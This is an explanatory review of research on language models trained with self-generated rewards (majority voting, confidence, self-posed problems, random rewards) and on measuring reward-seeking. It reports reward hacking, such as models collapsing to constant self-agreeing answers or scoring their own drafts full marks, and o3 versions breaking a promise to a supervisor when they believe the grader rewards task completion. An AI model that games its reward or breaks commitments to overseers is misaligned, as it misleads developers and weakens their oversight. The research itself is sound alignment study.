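They also discuss how the outer loop could run within a single lifetime. Some researchers think that patterns of brain activity can copy themselves from one circuit to another, with variations, so selection acts on them as it does on genes. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that these patterns could include reward functions. If so, an animal might evolve new final values during its lifetime.

Something has to determine which patterns spread. In the simulation they cite, by Dániel Czégel and colleagues, patterns spread according to how well they solved a problem the researchers had set, which means that outer loop also had a score. Without a score, the patterns best at getting copied would spread. A pattern that made gravel rewarding could then take over an animal's brain, and the animal would break its teeth on it. To prevent this, the brain would have to favour patterns that lead to food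 and suppress those that lead to injury, which it could do only if it already treated food as good and injury as bad.

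## Language models that generate their own reward

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on maths or coding problems, using a program that compares each answer with a known correct one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Somebody has to work out the correct answers first, which is slow and expensive. In 2025, several groups tried to do without these answers by having the model produce its own reward.

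Many of these experiments use a learning rule called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and the rule compares each answer's reward u with the others:

advantage = (u − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. This rule works with rewards from any source. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

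### Agreement among a model's own answers

In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, the model's most common answer takes the place of the correct one. The model answers each question 64 times, and the reward for an answer is

R = 1 if it matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of one benchmark, without the answers, and tested it on those same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

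| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well on MATH-500 when trained on its own majority answers as when trained on the correct ones. Models could also become more accurate than their original majority answers, because the method takes a new vote as the model improves. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority answers.

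This worked on AIME even though the most common answer was at first correct for only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the most common answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly earned 0. The paper calls this a "lucky hit".

This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 17 of 100 answers agree on the same wrong number, 5 are correct, and the other 78 are wrong in different ways. The 78 correctly get a reward of 0, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, so training on this question makes the popular mistake more common. The improvement has to come from questions on which the vote is right, and from habits learned on those questions that help on others.

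Some of those habits may have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the small Qwen model's score rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average answer length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from learning to stop and state an answer. On the hardest level, its score rose by only 17 points. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model doesn't already know enough about the task.

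### Confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for being sure of itself. Their method, Intuitor, scores an answer by its "self-certainty":

u = (1/n) × Σ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each possible token at position i, and U gives every token the same probability. The formula does not use the correct answer. The KL term is zero when the model gives every token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of only two words, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61.

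The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards. The first two benchmarks in the table test mathematics and the last two test programming.

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
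| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On maths, rewarding a model's confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. It worked better on programming, which the training problems did not cover. But much of this success may have depended on pretraining. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at first produced repetitive text and solved 0.2% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K. After training on its own confidence, it solved 71.1%. A measure of confidence contains no arithmetic, so the model must have learned most of what it needed earlier, from text that people wrote.

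The researchers also did for the model what natural selection does for an animal. They chose confidence as a proxy, like sweetness, because earlier work had found that confident answers were more often correct. They decided to reward confidence rather than doubt, which the same learning rule would have reinforced just as readily. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits the harm a poor proxy can do.

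### Problems that a model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, for example, the model may have to predict the output for an input of 4, find an input that gives 11, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the program and determines the right answer.

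The model earns separate rewards for solving and for proposing. If s is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, then

solving reward = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

proposing reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A problem that the model solves in half of its attempts therefore earns its proposer a reward of 0.5, and one it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. The formula gives the highest rewards to problems the model rarely solves, although the researchers describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. In training, wrong answers that are correctly formatted receive −0.5, and badly formatted answers receive −1.

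A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized for code improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on average across three programming benchmarks, and from 23.9% to 39.1% across six mathematics benchmarks. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, whose developers had used 57,000 problems prepared by people. The overall gain was larger for a 14-billion-parameter model (13.2 points) and smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model (5.7 points) and Llama 3.1 8B (3.2 points).

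The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already been trained on a great deal of code. It started this stage with one trivial program, which returns its input, and the researchers say even that was unnecessary.

The Python interpreter also provides information from outside the model. If the model answers 12 in all 64 attempts at the example above, a majority vote will confirm its mistake, but the program will still return 11. In this respect, the method is more like an animal learning about a berry by tasting it than one relying on what it already believes about berries.

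The Python interpreter determines whether an output matches, but the researchers decided that a match counts as success. They also decided that a valid problem must run without errors, avoid certain risky commands and give the same output twice. If they had rewarded wrong predictions, the interpreter could have been used to check those just as reliably. Both the facts and the standard therefore come from outside the model. This method also works only for problems that a program can check, so it can't be used to judge whether a model has given good advice to someone whose brother keeps asking for money.

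### When the most common answer is wrong

Majority voting has no such check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain a larger share of the vote with each round of training. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 30% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. If each round multiplies the weight of the winning answer by 1.5, the shares change as follows:

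| Round | Popular wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 69% | 15% |

Once all the answers to a question agree, they all earn the same reward, so further GRPO training on that question will not correct the shared answer if it is wrong.

Taking more votes reduces random sampling error but doesn't correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. As with the children who followed the majority on manioc, a vote favours whatever is already more common. If a model gives the wrong one of two answers 60% of the time, a majority vote over 65 samples will be wrong about 95% of the time.

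The easiest way to earn the full reward is to ignore the questions. A model that always answers "1" agrees with itself perfectly, so it scores as well as a model that is always right. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that long training on majority votes could lead to roughly this result. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model learned to give consistent answers unrelated to the question. Rewarding confidence carries a similar risk, because a model might become confident without being right, just as an animal might avoid surprise by staying in a dark room.

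In 2026, researchers tried several ways to improve rewards based on majority vote. *TTVS* keeps the vote but also trains the model on new variants of each question. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers, because a vote discards every answer except the most common one, including correct answers that are rare. *Tool Verification* uses an outside tool to check answers before the vote, which can keep a common wrong answer from winning.

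The last of these abandons a purely internal reward, which may be unavoidable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which appeared in November, adjusts training to account for votes that are unreliable because the sample is small. But it concludes that another kind of error cannot generally be identified or corrected without external supervision. Self-generated rewards can improve a model that is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake, but nobody has shown how a model could find out on its own whether it meets this condition.

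### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when its rewards are random, which casts doubt on some of the successes. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that rewarding wrong answers also brought significant gains. The effect was mostly confined to Qwen. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

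A random reward carries no information about which answers are better, so the improvement must have another cause. *Checking the Checkers* compares three explanations.

One explanation is that the learning rule limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can fall only to 72%. Its upper bound is 108%, which no probability can reach, so the limit only restricts decreases. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen models often reason by writing code, which happens to help with these problems.

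A second explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest from memory for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

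The third view is that the outcome depends on how strong the model is to begin with. Its supporters calculate that the bias from the limit is too small to have much effect, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so studies that use different prompts start from different baselines.

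The dispute is still open, but in all of these accounts the model already had the ability before the training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much a model can do without being told which answers are correct. In one test, its models trained on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed greatly, although the rewards were equally uninformative in both conditions. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

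This weakens the evidence from Qwen models on MATH-500, the source of several of the most impressive figures for self-generated rewards. The 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues found for Llama on the same benchmark is more convincing, since random rewards did little for Llama. Pretraining also had its own criterion of success, predicting what people had written. So a model that improves by agreeing with itself is drawing on standards it absorbed from people, and its success doesn't show that a learner could start without such standards.

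### Learning to please the grader

These experiments test whether a model can learn without an outside reward. Even in ordinary training, where the reward does come from outside, a model may come to pursue something its developers never specified. In a well-known example, researchers trained a program on a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to go for the coin, but this became obvious only when the researchers moved the coin.

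A model can learn to do whatever the grader will reward instead of what its developers want. The two aims produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain behaviour and that users or developers prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the models had no examples to imitate.

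If R₁ is how often a model shows the behaviour when it believes that the grader wants it, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes that the grader wants the opposite, the measure is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. To test the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or the developer's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

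They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Most tests concerned harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the gap changed much less. This is evidence against the idea that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

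In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. However, believing that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped it from lying.

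The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main programming tests, and it may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the forum author vigji tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect, though this was a small course project on one model. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues found a much larger preference for the grader in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. On one question of style, that model shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

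The method can't determine whether pleasing the grader has become a final value. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want something else and seek approval to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

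Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a theory of behavioural changes like the one Højmark and colleagues measured in one model. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common, much as population genetics does for inherited traits. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training procedures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

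An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis, which a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose a model starts out 10,000 times more likely to use a habit that suits one kind of task than to think about what the grader rewards. Both strategies earn the reward, and each round of training in which a strategy is rewarded multiplies its weight by 1.1. After 200 rounds on one kind of task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 10,000 times more likely. If the 200 rounds are split evenly between two kinds of task that need different habits, each habit's weight grows for only 100 rounds, while the weight of thinking about the grader grows for all 200. Its weight relative to each habit rises by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which is just enough to overtake them.

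If this is right, a model can acquire an objective that nobody gave it. It does so because training strengthens whatever led to a reward that was there from the start, not because the model compares objectives and picks one. Natural selection strengthened a taste for sugar in the same way, without anyone intending it, and the video game program came to seek the right-hand end of the level because a coin had been there. Acquiring a new objective this way is compatible with Cosmides and Tooby's argument, which is about whether a learner could settle on a criterion without already having one.

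### A model that names its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small project, comes closest to testing that. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model had to give a number from 0 to 9, with no guidance about what deserved a high one, and that number became the reward for the answer. In half of the runs, the request for a number also included a statement that the model could use this chance to shape itself.

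Zhong ran the training 60 times, with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order. The runs produced very different models. Some generated claims to have feelings, others generated declarations of love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and one generated strings of hyphenated nonsense. Another generated statements that its draft was complete and deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, while the identities given by the trained models included Llama 3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

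Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of its design choices. Some of the claims about feelings also mean little, because many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question. Before this training, the model already had a rough standard for rating answers, learned from human text and from its developers. When it named a single number at that stage, the number was usually 9. Zhong also decided that the number would count as a reward and that higher numbers would be better.

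Even with that much help, the model's own ratings did not lead it to any particular goal, and small accidents early in a run probably had a large effect on the result. The model that produced nonsense and the one that expressed love for the universe were both trained on their own ratings. A reader can easily tell which turned out worse, but only by a standard that was not part of the training.
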